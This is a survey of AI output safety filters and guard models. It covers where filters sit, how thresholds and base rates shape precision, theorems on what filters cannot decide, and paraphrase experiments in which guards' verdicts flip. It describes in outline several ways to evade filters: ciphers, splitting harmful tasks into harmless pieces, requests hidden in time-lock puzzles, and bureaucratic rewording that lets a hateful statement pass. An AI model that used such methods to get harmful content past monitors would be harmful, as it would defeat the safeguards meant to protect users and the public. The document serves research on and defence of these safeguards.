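# Output safety filters and harm that is settled earlier in generation

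## What output filters read, and the claim about them

An output safety filter is a program that checks a generative AI system's output, such as an answer or an image, and can block it before anyone sees it. Companies use these filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests works only most of the time, and people keep finding phrasings that get past it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed commercial models have a built-in mechanism of this sort, often a filter on both input and output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, describes such filtering as very effective against accidental harm and misuse.

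Critics object that a filter on finished output responds to wording and style, while the harmful content was settled earlier, in the request, the model's plan, its internal computations, or the first steps of forming an image. If they are right, much of the effort that goes into output filters is aimed at the wrong stage. But the objection combines several claims, and people often count evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

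### Where a filter can sit

A prompt filter reads the request and can reject it before the model runs. This takes little compute, but the filter has to judge the request without seeing the model's response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Given the same prompt, one model may refuse and another may list the steps.

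An output filter in the strict sense reads the finished answer or image. OpenAI's moderation service is a well-known example for text. A developer sends it a passage, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm.

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Many are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one from Alibaba. Its input includes a written safety policy and the dialogue so far, and it writes out a severity level, a harm category and, for answers, whether the answer is a refusal.

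Chatbots usually show their words as they write them, so an operator whose filter checks only finished answers must either hold the answer back or let the user read unchecked text. Streaming classifiers are designed to avoid this choice by scoring an answer repeatedly while the model is still writing it. One version of Qwen3Guard scores every new word fragment, and the classifiers that Anthropic deploys on its Claude models include streaming ones.

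Harmful content can also be detected at two points inside the generation process. At each step, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect harmful content from them. Only someone who runs the model can access these numbers, and a probe works only on the model it was trained on. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this reasoning text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the same international survey, warn that if developers train a model on feedback about its reasoning text, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the bad output.

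Image systems have the same layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request before generation, and a second model checks the text and pictures that go into the generator and then the finished image. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new image models, made a harmless picture 77.0% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The 21.9% combines blocks from every layer, so it doesn't show how much the check on the finished image contributed.

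### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an answer. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless answers. Outsiders often can't see what threshold was chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag with its scores but does not disclose the threshold. François and colleagues add that some commercial services give no probability scores, so a developer cannot work out how they would behave at another threshold.

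A filter's benchmark score can depend heavily on its settings. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public collection of prompts, the largest version scored 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public collection, the order reversed, and the same classifier scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. So when two filters differ by ten points on a benchmark, part of the gap may reflect different policies on what counts as unsafe rather than a difference in how accurately they classify text.

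A streaming classifier checks each answer hundreds of times, so a single false positive would stop the text. To prevent this, the classifier usually stops the text only after two unsafe results in a row.

### What "earlier" can mean

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁) for every possible next token *tᵢ*, given the prompt and everything written so far. It then samples one token, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. "Earlier" can therefore mean after the prompt but before the first token, during the reasoning text, or a third of the way through the answer.

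A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, begins with random noise and turns it into a picture through repeated denoising steps. Each step updates the whole picture, so an earlier state is a noisier version of the whole picture rather than a finished part of it. An in-generation detector reads one of these intermediate states. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes a detector that works at a step where the image still looks like white noise to a person.

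Researchers can find out when a feature of an output is settled by rerunning generation from partway through. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) describes the procedure for both text and image models. For text, researchers might cut off the last part of a story about a cat and have the model write it again many times. If the new endings are all still about the cat, the cat was settled before the cut, but if some are about a dog, it wasn't. For an image, they add noise back and denoise it again. By varying how much of the output they remove, they can locate the stretch, often a short one, in which the feature becomes fixed. *Critical windows* (2024) used that term for the narrow intervals of denoising that determine a feature of the final image. *Blink of an eye* extended the idea to text, and the features it can cover include whether an output is safe.

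### Three claims in one

The critics' complaint contains a claim about surfaces, a claim about timing and a claim about monitoring.

The surface claim is that filters react to surface features, meaning wording, format, style or colour that can change while the content stays the same. The test is to change these features, keep the content fixed and see whether the filter's verdict changes. A filter that relies on surface features can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Saglam and Kalogerias observe that an answer can be polite and free of profanity and still give detailed instructions for a crime. A harmless answer can also share most of its vocabulary with a dangerous one. The Qwen team wrote training prompts in pairs, such as a request for a bomb and a request for a cake with the same grammatical structure, so that its classifier would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger.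 This effort shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that the pairs solved it.

The timing claim is that harm is settled early. Evidence that harm is readable early, meaning predictable from an early stage, doesn't establish this. Both properties depend on *p*, the probability that the finished output will be harmful given everything up to the present point. Harm is readable if *p* differs enough between cases for a classifier to tell them apart, but it is settled only if *p* is close to 0 or 1. If *p* is 0.7 halfway through an answer, for example, a monitor that raises the alarm at every such point will be right seven times in ten. That is far better than chance, but three in ten continuations would still have been harmless.

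In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a streaming classifier to estimate something very like *p*. For each partial answer, four language models write four continuations each, a guard model scores the sixteen completed texts, and the average score becomes the training target. Earlier streaming classifiers estimated whether the text so far was already unsafe. The two approaches differ when an answer stops just as it announces the first step in building a bomb, because nothing in the text is harmful yet but most continuations would be. However, the four models need not include the one that wrote the answer. A high score means that a typical model would probably continue harmfully, but it doesn't show whether the model that wrote the answer was already bound to do so.

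A probe can also read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use to settle its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes on the hidden state at the line break before the second line. In the largest models of three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, although the probes could read the rhyme there. Those two models instead used the rhyming word at the end of the first line. The rhyme may well have been fixed early in all three models, but in Qwen and Llama it was not fixed at the place where the probe found it.

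Some published standards of evidence therefore look lenient. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tests whether traits of an answer, such as its length, can be predicted from hidden states before the model generates the first token, and counts any non-trivial success as evidence that the model plans its response. By the reasoning above, such a success shows only that those traits can be read from the hidden states.

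The monitoring claim, that looking earlier catches more, doesn't follow from the other two. A finished answer includes its opening, so a classifier that reads only the opening has less information than one that reads the whole answer. Its advantage is the chance to stop harmful text before it reaches the screen. If an earlier monitor does catch more, the likely reason is that it reads something the output lacks (the request, the hidden states, the reasoning text) or is a better classifier. A fair comparison runs both monitors on the same items at the same false-alarm rate. An early monitor can still have the surface problem, since a probe can also rely on wording.

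### Where the harm lies

How much a filter could catch even in principle depends on where the harm is, and three cases need separating.

In disguised harm, the output contains the harmful content but hides it in an unusual form, such as coded language or an odd format or drawing style. The output includes everything a filter needs to detect the harm, so a better output filter could in principle fix the failure.

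Contextual harm can be detected only by reading the answer together with the prompt or the conversation history. "Yes, twice that amount would also work" could be about cake or poison, depending on the question. A filter that reads only the answer cannot tell which, but an exchange classifier might, because it also reads the question.

Harm can also lie in a purpose that no single output shows. Someone who wants to defraud a company's staff might ask for an organisation chart, a polite payment reminder and an explanation of how firms approve invoices, all of which honest people also ask for. Splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless is called decomposition. François and colleagues remark that users' intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. Looking earlier helps only where the purpose has left a trace, perhaps in an account's history or in the reasoning text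 of an AI agent that is carrying out the whole plan. If the user has never mentioned the purpose, a monitor has very little to find in one exchange.

Results don't carry over easily between disguised instructions and decomposed tasks. A filter that misses disguised instructions may just need better training, but when a filter misses a decomposed task, that doesn't show that style caused the miss.

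### Measures, and what a false alarm costs

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The F1 score combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, and is usually reported on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

The natural measure for the surface claim is the label flip rate, the share of items for which at least one rewording reverses the filter's verdict. This rate rises with the number of rewordings tried, so flip rates from studies that tried different numbers are not comparable. For example, if each rewording had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, one rewording would flip 5% of items and ten would flip about 40%.

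Streaming classifiers also need to be measured on how promptly they raise an alarm. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes before the end of the sentence that human annotators marked as harmful, and otherwise as late or missed. In 91% of their test items, the marked sentence was the first in the answer, so a good score mostly reflects how a classifier handles the start of an answer.

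Precision depends on how common harm is, and this catches many readers out. Take 10,000 answers of which 3.6% are harmful, roughly the rate that Mishra and colleagues found across seven open models. That makes 360 harmful answers and 9,640 harmless ones. Let a filter have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which sounds respectable:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
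| Flagged | 324 | 482 | 806 |
| Passed | 36 | 9,158 | 9,194 |
| Total | 360 | 9,640 | 10,000 |

Of the 806 flagged answers, 324 (40%) are harmful, so most of the people this filter blocks have done nothing wrong. Catching every harmful answer would raise precision only to 43%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 77%. Real filters fall in this range. In the same study, the guard model WildGuard, reading prompt and answer without extra training, caught 73.5% of the harmful answers at a precision of 50%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.7%.

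The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict a filter's performance in use from its benchmark scores. On a test set that is half harmful, the filter in the table would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. When 3.6% of answers are harmful, its F1 is 0.56. That rate is probably high for ordinary traffic, because about half of the prompts behind it were labeled malicious. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of this filter's flags would be correct, and it would make more sense to use a flag to trigger a second check than to block the answer.

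## What theory says a filter on finished output can and cannot decide

A few theorems describe mistakes that no training could remove from a filter, even with more data and a better classifier. Some questions about a text have no algorithm that always answers them, some take more computing time than a filter has, and some depend on facts that the finished text doesn't contain.

### Programs, codes and harmless pieces

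*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a function on strings of text. The provider chooses a set *P* of permissible strings. The filter leaves a string unchanged if it is in *P* and otherwise replaces it with a permissible one, such as a refusal. A rule is syntactic if it concerns the form of the text (no slurs from a given list) and semantic if it concerns the meaning (no instructions for illegal acts). Syntactic rules are easy to check, so the difficulty is mostly in checking semantic ones.

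Language models write code, and a provider may want to block code that would work as malware. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how their code is written. It shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. Suppose a filter could always correctly predict whether a program will delete the user's files. Someone could give it a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. The filter could then be used to determine whether any calculation ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation. A filter on prompts has the same limit, because prompts can contain programs too.

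The theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, because real computers have finite memory and real answers have a maximum length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) later considered a model that can produce any finite string and a policy that is a fixed set of forbidden strings. They showed that a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every other, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. This holds even if the guard can also read the prompt.

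The proof starts from the assumption that a perfect guard exists. To test any string *w*, a computer could run the model on one prompt and random seed after another until *w* came out, which must happen eventually, and then give the guard that prompt and *w*. The verdict would show whether *w* is forbidden, so the search and the guard together would form an algorithm that decides which strings are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, since an engineer could make a guard with finitely many errors perfect by adding a list of corrections.

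A ban on certain phrases is decidable, so a filter can enforce it perfectly. Policies about whether a text is true or what a program does when it runs can be undecidable if answers have no maximum length. With a maximum length, every such fixed policy is decidable in principle, because a finite table could hold all the verdicts. But for answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would have 10⁵⁰⁰ entries. Amer and colleagues consider it more promising to monitor a program while it runs. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions. This monitoring takes place after the stage at which an output filter works, whereas the critics want checks before that stage.

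Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does hold for answers of limited length. It uses invertible transformations, such as ciphers. They require that if a string *x* is impermissible, its transformed version *g*(*x*) is too, provided the recipient can undo *g*. They also assume that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the provider doesn't know which ones the user can undo. It follows that *P* is either empty or contains every string, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

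To prove this, suppose that *P* contains some strings but not others. Pick a forbidden string *y*, a permitted string *z*, and a transformation that turns *y* into *z*. When *z* appears, it may be a transformed *y*, which the user may be able to recover. So *z* ought to be forbidden, which contradicts the assumption.

The result depends heavily on the word "may", because the proof treats a transformation that the user could conceivably undo as one that the user can undo. That is reasonable if the aim is a guarantee, but a filter that only has to be right nearly always can assume that an apparent soup recipe is not an encoded message. The theorem doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues, because it depends on who receives the output, whereas their policy is a fixed set of strings regardless of the reader. The theorem also covers only filters that read only the output. Glukhov, Shumailov and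 colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, the conference version of the same work, that this strict result would not apply to a method that also takes the user's input into account.

Their argument from composition also applies to syntactic rules. Suppose an impermissible text is *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each piece *eᵢ* is permissible and the structure *S* specifies how the user should join them. If the user obtains the pieces in separate conversations, the filter only checks whether each piece belongs to *P*, the set of permissible texts, and every piece does. Even a filter that permits only two outputs lets through one bit of information per answer, and enough bits can spell out any text. Only a filter that permits a single output could rule this out.

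The user has to know *S*, however, and that may be the hard part. Anyone can assemble any text from the letters of the alphabet, but they must already know the text to arrange them, so a model that supplies the letters teaches them nothing. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much a set of answers raises a person's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. They require a defence to keep the expected increase below a bound, and they prove that any such defence makes the model less useful. One defence they analyse withholds answers at random, more often when the possible leak is larger, so honest users who need the same facts sometimes don't get them. Benchmarks are needed to measure how often people can actually assemble harm from harmless pieces.

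### Filters with less time than the model

An algorithm may exist but be too slow for a filter to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its theorems on this limit, using time-lock puzzles from cryptography. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes about *t* sequential steps, which extra processors can't speed up.

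In the best-known version, the solver must find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, the product of two primes. The solver has to start with *r* and square repeatedly, *t* times in all. For *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut by dividing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeping the remainder 4, and computing 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that when the primes are very large, nobody can find a comparable shortcut without knowing them.

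Ball and colleagues prove that prompt filters can fail for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that elicit harmful output from it, but that can't be distinguished from the innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The adversarial prompts hide the request in a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Another variant uses a key that the model publishes and assumes that public-key encryption exists. Both variants cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible".

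Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters allows the filter to read both the prompt and the answer, and even to run for longer than the model, which should make filtering easier. They represent harm by a function that assigns zero to a harmless output and higher numbers to worse ones. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this function during use, because it represents the output's later effects in the world. They prove that for every language model, there is a second model of similar speed and a harm function under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The proof again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

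How far this result applies to a real filter depends on the kind of harm. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns outputs whose harm can be detected only with more computation than the filter has available. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The proof also constructs the harm function together with the second model. This function almost always agrees with a given measure of harm on the first model's outputs, but the theorem doesn't show that a filter would fail to detect harm as any particular company defines it.

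Glukhov and colleagues left a gap, because enciphered text often looks strange and a cautious filter could block whatever it can't read. Ball and colleagues' proof closes that gap within its setting. No efficient test can distinguish the harmful outputs in the proof from ordinary ones, and the user and the model don't need to share a secret.

Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading answers without seeing the model's weights or hidden states, isn't enough to make a model safe. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, states more precisely that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the environment that will act on the output. The paper also argues that government auditors should have access to the weights, and that developers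 should spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

The theorems show only that such models exist, and the model in the proof behaves oddly. Ball and colleagues grant that it may seem contrived, but they argue that an outside body's filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that attackers have exploited weaknesses that seemed artificial before, including one in Ethereum smart contracts that someone used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The first argument is strong for a regulator who can't see inside the models. It is weaker for a company that filters its own model, because the company has the weights and needs a filter that works only for that model.

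The required gap in speed is also larger than the gap in model size might suggest. Ball and colleagues point out that guard models are far smaller than leading chatbots, with about 12 billion parameters in the largest version of Meta's Llama Guard. But the formal theorem on prompts covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some *ε* below 1, which excludes a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time. If *ε* were one half, for example, a puzzle of a trillion steps would correspond to filters limited to fewer than about a million steps.

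### What the answer leaves out

A filter that reads only a model's answer also faces a simpler limit, which doesn't depend on cryptography. Suppose a model answers "Yes, at six" to 100 different questions. Seventy are harmless, such as whether a train leaves this evening. The other 30 are harmful, such as a burglar asking whether a guard goes off duty. The filter receives the same input each time, so it makes 30 mistakes if it passes the answer and 70 if it blocks it. Blocking a share *q* of the answers at random gives 70*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 40*q* expected mistakes, which is lowest when *q* is 0, so even a filter that interpreted the answer perfectly would average at least 30 mistakes.

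A filter that also reads the question may do better, if the questions help to separate the cases. Suppose it can tell apart two kinds of question, A and B:

| What the filter reads | Harmful | Harmless | Best verdict | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 | 70 | Pass | 30 |
| Answer and question of kind A | 28 | 12 | Block | 12 |
| Answer and question of kind B | 2 | 58 | Pass | 2 |

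If the filter also reads the question, it makes 14 mistakes instead of 30. If both kinds of question had been 30% harmful, it would still have made 30. In general, inputs that the filter can't tell apart form a group, and the fewest mistakes it can make in each group is the smaller of the harmful and harmless counts. The minimum total is the sum of these numbers over all groups. Splitting a group can lower that total but can't raise it.

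*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the general form of this limit for safeguards on AI agents, which act through tools such as email and payments. Once an operator decides what share of violations the safeguard may miss, the available information determines the minimum share of harmless actions the safeguard must block. With the same information, no classifier or combination of classifiers can block a smaller share without missing more violations. Additional information never raises this minimum, but it doesn't always lower it. In the example, the filter that reads the question misses 2 of the 30 harmful answers and blocks 12 harmless ones. To miss only 2, an answer-only filter would have to block about 93% of all answers at random, including 65 harmless ones.

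Ray assumes here that a block doesn't change the safeguard's next input, which fails if an agent tries something else after a block. The minimum also describes the best possible filter. A real classifier may make poor use of the question, so only measurement can show how much the question helps it.

### The limit on looking early

The same arithmetic also limits a monitor that reads a model's hidden states too early. A language model samples its tokens at random, so one prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose 100 runs start from the same prompt and 30 of them end in a harmful answer. All 100 runs have the same hidden states before the first token, so a monitor that reads only those states receives the same input every time and will misjudge at least 30 of the answers on average. An output filter reads the answers themselves and might make no mistakes.

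An early state can hold context that the answer lacks, such as the question, but it can't contain the results of random draws that haven't happened yet. If, given that state, the finished output will be harmful with probability *p*, the lowest possible error rate for predicting harm is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is zero only if the outcome is already settled. An operator may want to stop every request with a 30% chance of a harmful answer, and an early monitor can do that well, but it will block on average 70 harmless answers for every 30 harmful ones.

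This limit disappears in principle if generation involves no randomness or the monitor also has the random seed. The early state then determines the answer, although working it out may take as much computation as letting the model write it.

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the text so far by a fixed calculation, so anyone with the weights could recompute them. A probe that reads these states therefore has no more information, in Ray's sense, than an ideal filter that reads the prompt and everything the model has written, including its reasoning text. The probe may still have an advantage, because the model has already done a long computation that the filter would have to repeat. That could make access to the model's internals useful in Ball and colleagues' setting, because the filters in their theorems fail for lack of computing time.

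### How far the theorems reach

The theorems would hold even for a filter that interpreted language perfectly, so they can't support the claim that real filters react to wording or style. They also don't show that harm is settled early in generation.

They are also worst-case results. In the 2024 version of their argument, Glukhov and colleagues say undecidability shows only that some cases can't be verified. They add that attackers may not be able to find or exploit those cases reliably, and that insisting on verification may be too conservative. They worry more about codes and composition, which an attacker could use reliably. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no positive lower bound on a guard's average error, since the infinitely many strings it misjudges could all be strings that nobody ever sees. They recommend that a policy about meaning or effects specify a tolerated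 error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification to guardrail classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It defines harmful regions in each classifier's internal representations, checks whether the classifier flags everything in them, and reports "safety holes" in all of the classifiers. Those classifiers therefore offer no guarantee, but we can't infer from a hole how many real messages would get through it.

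Other failures may be fixable. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) examines what happens inside guard models, including a version of Llama Guard, when they are given encoded prompts. In some cases the disguised content could be recovered from the guard's activations, but the guard still returned "safe". The theorems explain failures by the filter lacking the information or the time to decode the content. That explanation doesn't fit these cases well, and better safety training might help. The experiment didn't test whether the guard could have used the content to reach its verdict, so the cause remains open.

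Ball and colleagues' theorems show that a worst-case guarantee requires access to the model's internals, but they don't prove that a monitor with that access would succeed where an outside filter fails. Glukhov and colleagues left internal representations out of their analysis because they expected them to be at best proxies for harm, with errors and weaknesses like those of other machine-learning methods. In the proof about prompt filters, the model recovers the concealed request before acting on it, so a monitor inside the model would have something to detect. Experiments are needed to find out whether a probe trained on ordinary examples would recognise it.

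## Tests that change wording or style and keep the content

The hardest part of testing the surface claim is rewording an answer without changing its meaning, because a different verdict may be correct if the meaning changes.

### Paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran this test on six guard models: a smaller and a larger version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard estimates the probability that an answer is safe, and an estimate below 0.5 counts as unsafe. Qwen 1.5, a small Alibaba model, wrote the answers in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on implicit hate speech. The same model then rewrote each answer in several ways, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The researchers kept only the rewrites that the model itself judged equivalent to the original.

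The guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are harmless refusals, but the guard would have blocked the second, perhaps because it contains the word "unsafe".

Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand, from formal apologies to pirate talk, and scored each one after many different prompts. With the larger Llama Guard, every refusal averaged above 0.95, so large failures were rare. But most of the refusals scored more than 0.9 below a standard refusal after at least one prompt.

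The automatic paraphrases are less certain to keep the original meaning than the handwritten ones. To check the judge, Pinneri and Louizos gave it 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When it answered "yes" or "no", people had rated 64% of the pairs it accepted at least 4 out of 5. When the researchers accepted only its most confident answers, that share rose to 92%, but the judge missed over nine in ten of the pairs rated that high. The error rate among the paraphrases is probably lower than these figures suggest, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were that similar, while deliberate paraphrases usually are. Still, some paraphrases that changed the meaning were accepted, such as "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which are different instructions, and a single bad paraphrase is enough to count an answer as flipped.

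Pinneri and Louizos calculated the label flip rate separately for three bins, according to the score of the original wording: confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
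| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

### Which flips let harm through

If a guard confidently rates an answer unsafe but rates a paraphrase of it safe, the paraphrase gets through, and so does the harm if the answer really was harmful. A flip in the other direction blocks a paraphrase of an answer the guard confidently rated safe, which is a false alarm if the answer was harmless. The table therefore seems to show that rewording often gets harmful answers past a guard and very rarely gets harmless ones blocked.

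That reading needs caution because the confidently unsafe bins appear to be tiny. Pinneri and Louizos don't give their sizes, but the percentages give some indication. When they split the answers at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of the answers flagged by the larger Llama Guard flipped, which matches 13 out of 22. For the smaller version the rate was 79.49%, which matches 31 out of 39. The rates for all six guards fit groups of fewer than 60 answers, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the groups were large. With 13 flips out of 22, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 77%. The confidently safe bin must be far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers. A rate under 1% in that bin could therefore mean nearly as many flipped answers as a rate of 50% in the confidently unsafe bin.

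Chance would also produce some of this asymmetry. The guard normally passes nearly all of these answers. If wording adds a random error to its score, the few answers it flags will include some whose wording happened to push the score below the threshold, and most other wordings would bring them back above it. Such a flip corrects a false alarm. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the answers by the guard's own score, not by human labels, so their rates don't separate these corrections from real misses. The guards' labels were also unreliable. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labeled answers, both ShieldGemma models were right less than half the time.

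Some of the misses were real, though. A statement that mentally disabled people should be kept apart from society scored 0.26 with the larger Llama Guard. Rephrasing the same proposal in a more bureaucratic tone, as an official recommendation for everyone's benefit, raised the score to 0.87, which was enough for it to pass.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then tried to repair the guards without human labels, by training each one to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. The procedure converts each of the guard's current scores *pᵢ* into a logit, *zᵢ* = log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then uses Bowley's skewness, (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), to measure how lopsided the logits are, where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are their quartiles.

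The skewness of the paraphrases' scores determines a common target *p̂*. If the skewness is positive, a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and the target is the 25th percentile, which pulls those outliers down. If a few scored much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|.

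Suppose a guard scores five paraphrases 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.51, so training toward the mean would teach the guard to pass all five. The skewness of the logits is about 0.75, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.20, and the guard learns to block them. In the experiments, training toward the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upward, and accuracy on BeaverTails fell.

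The procedure moves a guard's outlying scores toward the scores it gives most wordings of the same answer, without using information about which answers are harmful. If a guard misses most wordings of a harmful answer and catches only one or two, training may therefore teach it to miss them all.

After the repair, the main measure, the average flip rate across the three bins, fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guards. But the average gives the tiny unsafe bin as much weight as the huge safe one, and scores can move between bins without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, yet it cut the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous bin from 50% to 3%.

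The rates on either side of 0.5 avoid that problem:

| Guard model | Flagged answers that flipped, before and after training | Passed answers that flipped, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 79.7% → 65.3% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
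| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

Among flagged answers, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45%, a smaller improvement than the headline result, and among passed answers the rate rose for five of the six guards. The improvement may also be partly due to the guards flagging more answers after training. The smallest counts that fit the smaller Llama Guard's rates are 31 flips among 39 flagged answers before training and 32 among 87 afterwards. For the larger Granite Guardian, they are 47 of 59 and 66 of 101. If those are the real counts, these two guards' rates fell because they flagged more answers, while the number of flips rose slightly for Llama Guard and by 19 for Granite Guardian.

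To test whether the training generalized beyond its own examples, Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in four styles that the guards hadn't trained on: Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate. Flip rates for confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards. For confidently safe answers, they rose for three guards, most for the larger Granite Guardian, from 18.9% to 26.9%. Before the training, these styles flipped between 6% and 49% of confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for plain rewording. Operators whose users write in unusual styles can therefore expect false alarms as well as misses.

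The retrained guards evaluated the same finished answers as before, without access to the model's hidden states or reasoning text. Any improvement therefore means that at least part of their sensitivity to wording came from how they had been trained, not from the stage at which they check the output. A monitor that runs earlier in generation might still do better or worse on the same answers, but Pinneri and Louizos didn't test one.

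### Words that stand in for harm

A paraphrase changes many words at once, so when a guard's verdict flips, it's unclear which of them mattered. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested one possible cause by comparing guards' verdicts on the same harmful answers with and without a refusal phrase. The harmful text stayed the same word for word, so its meaning didn't shift as it might in a paraphrase.

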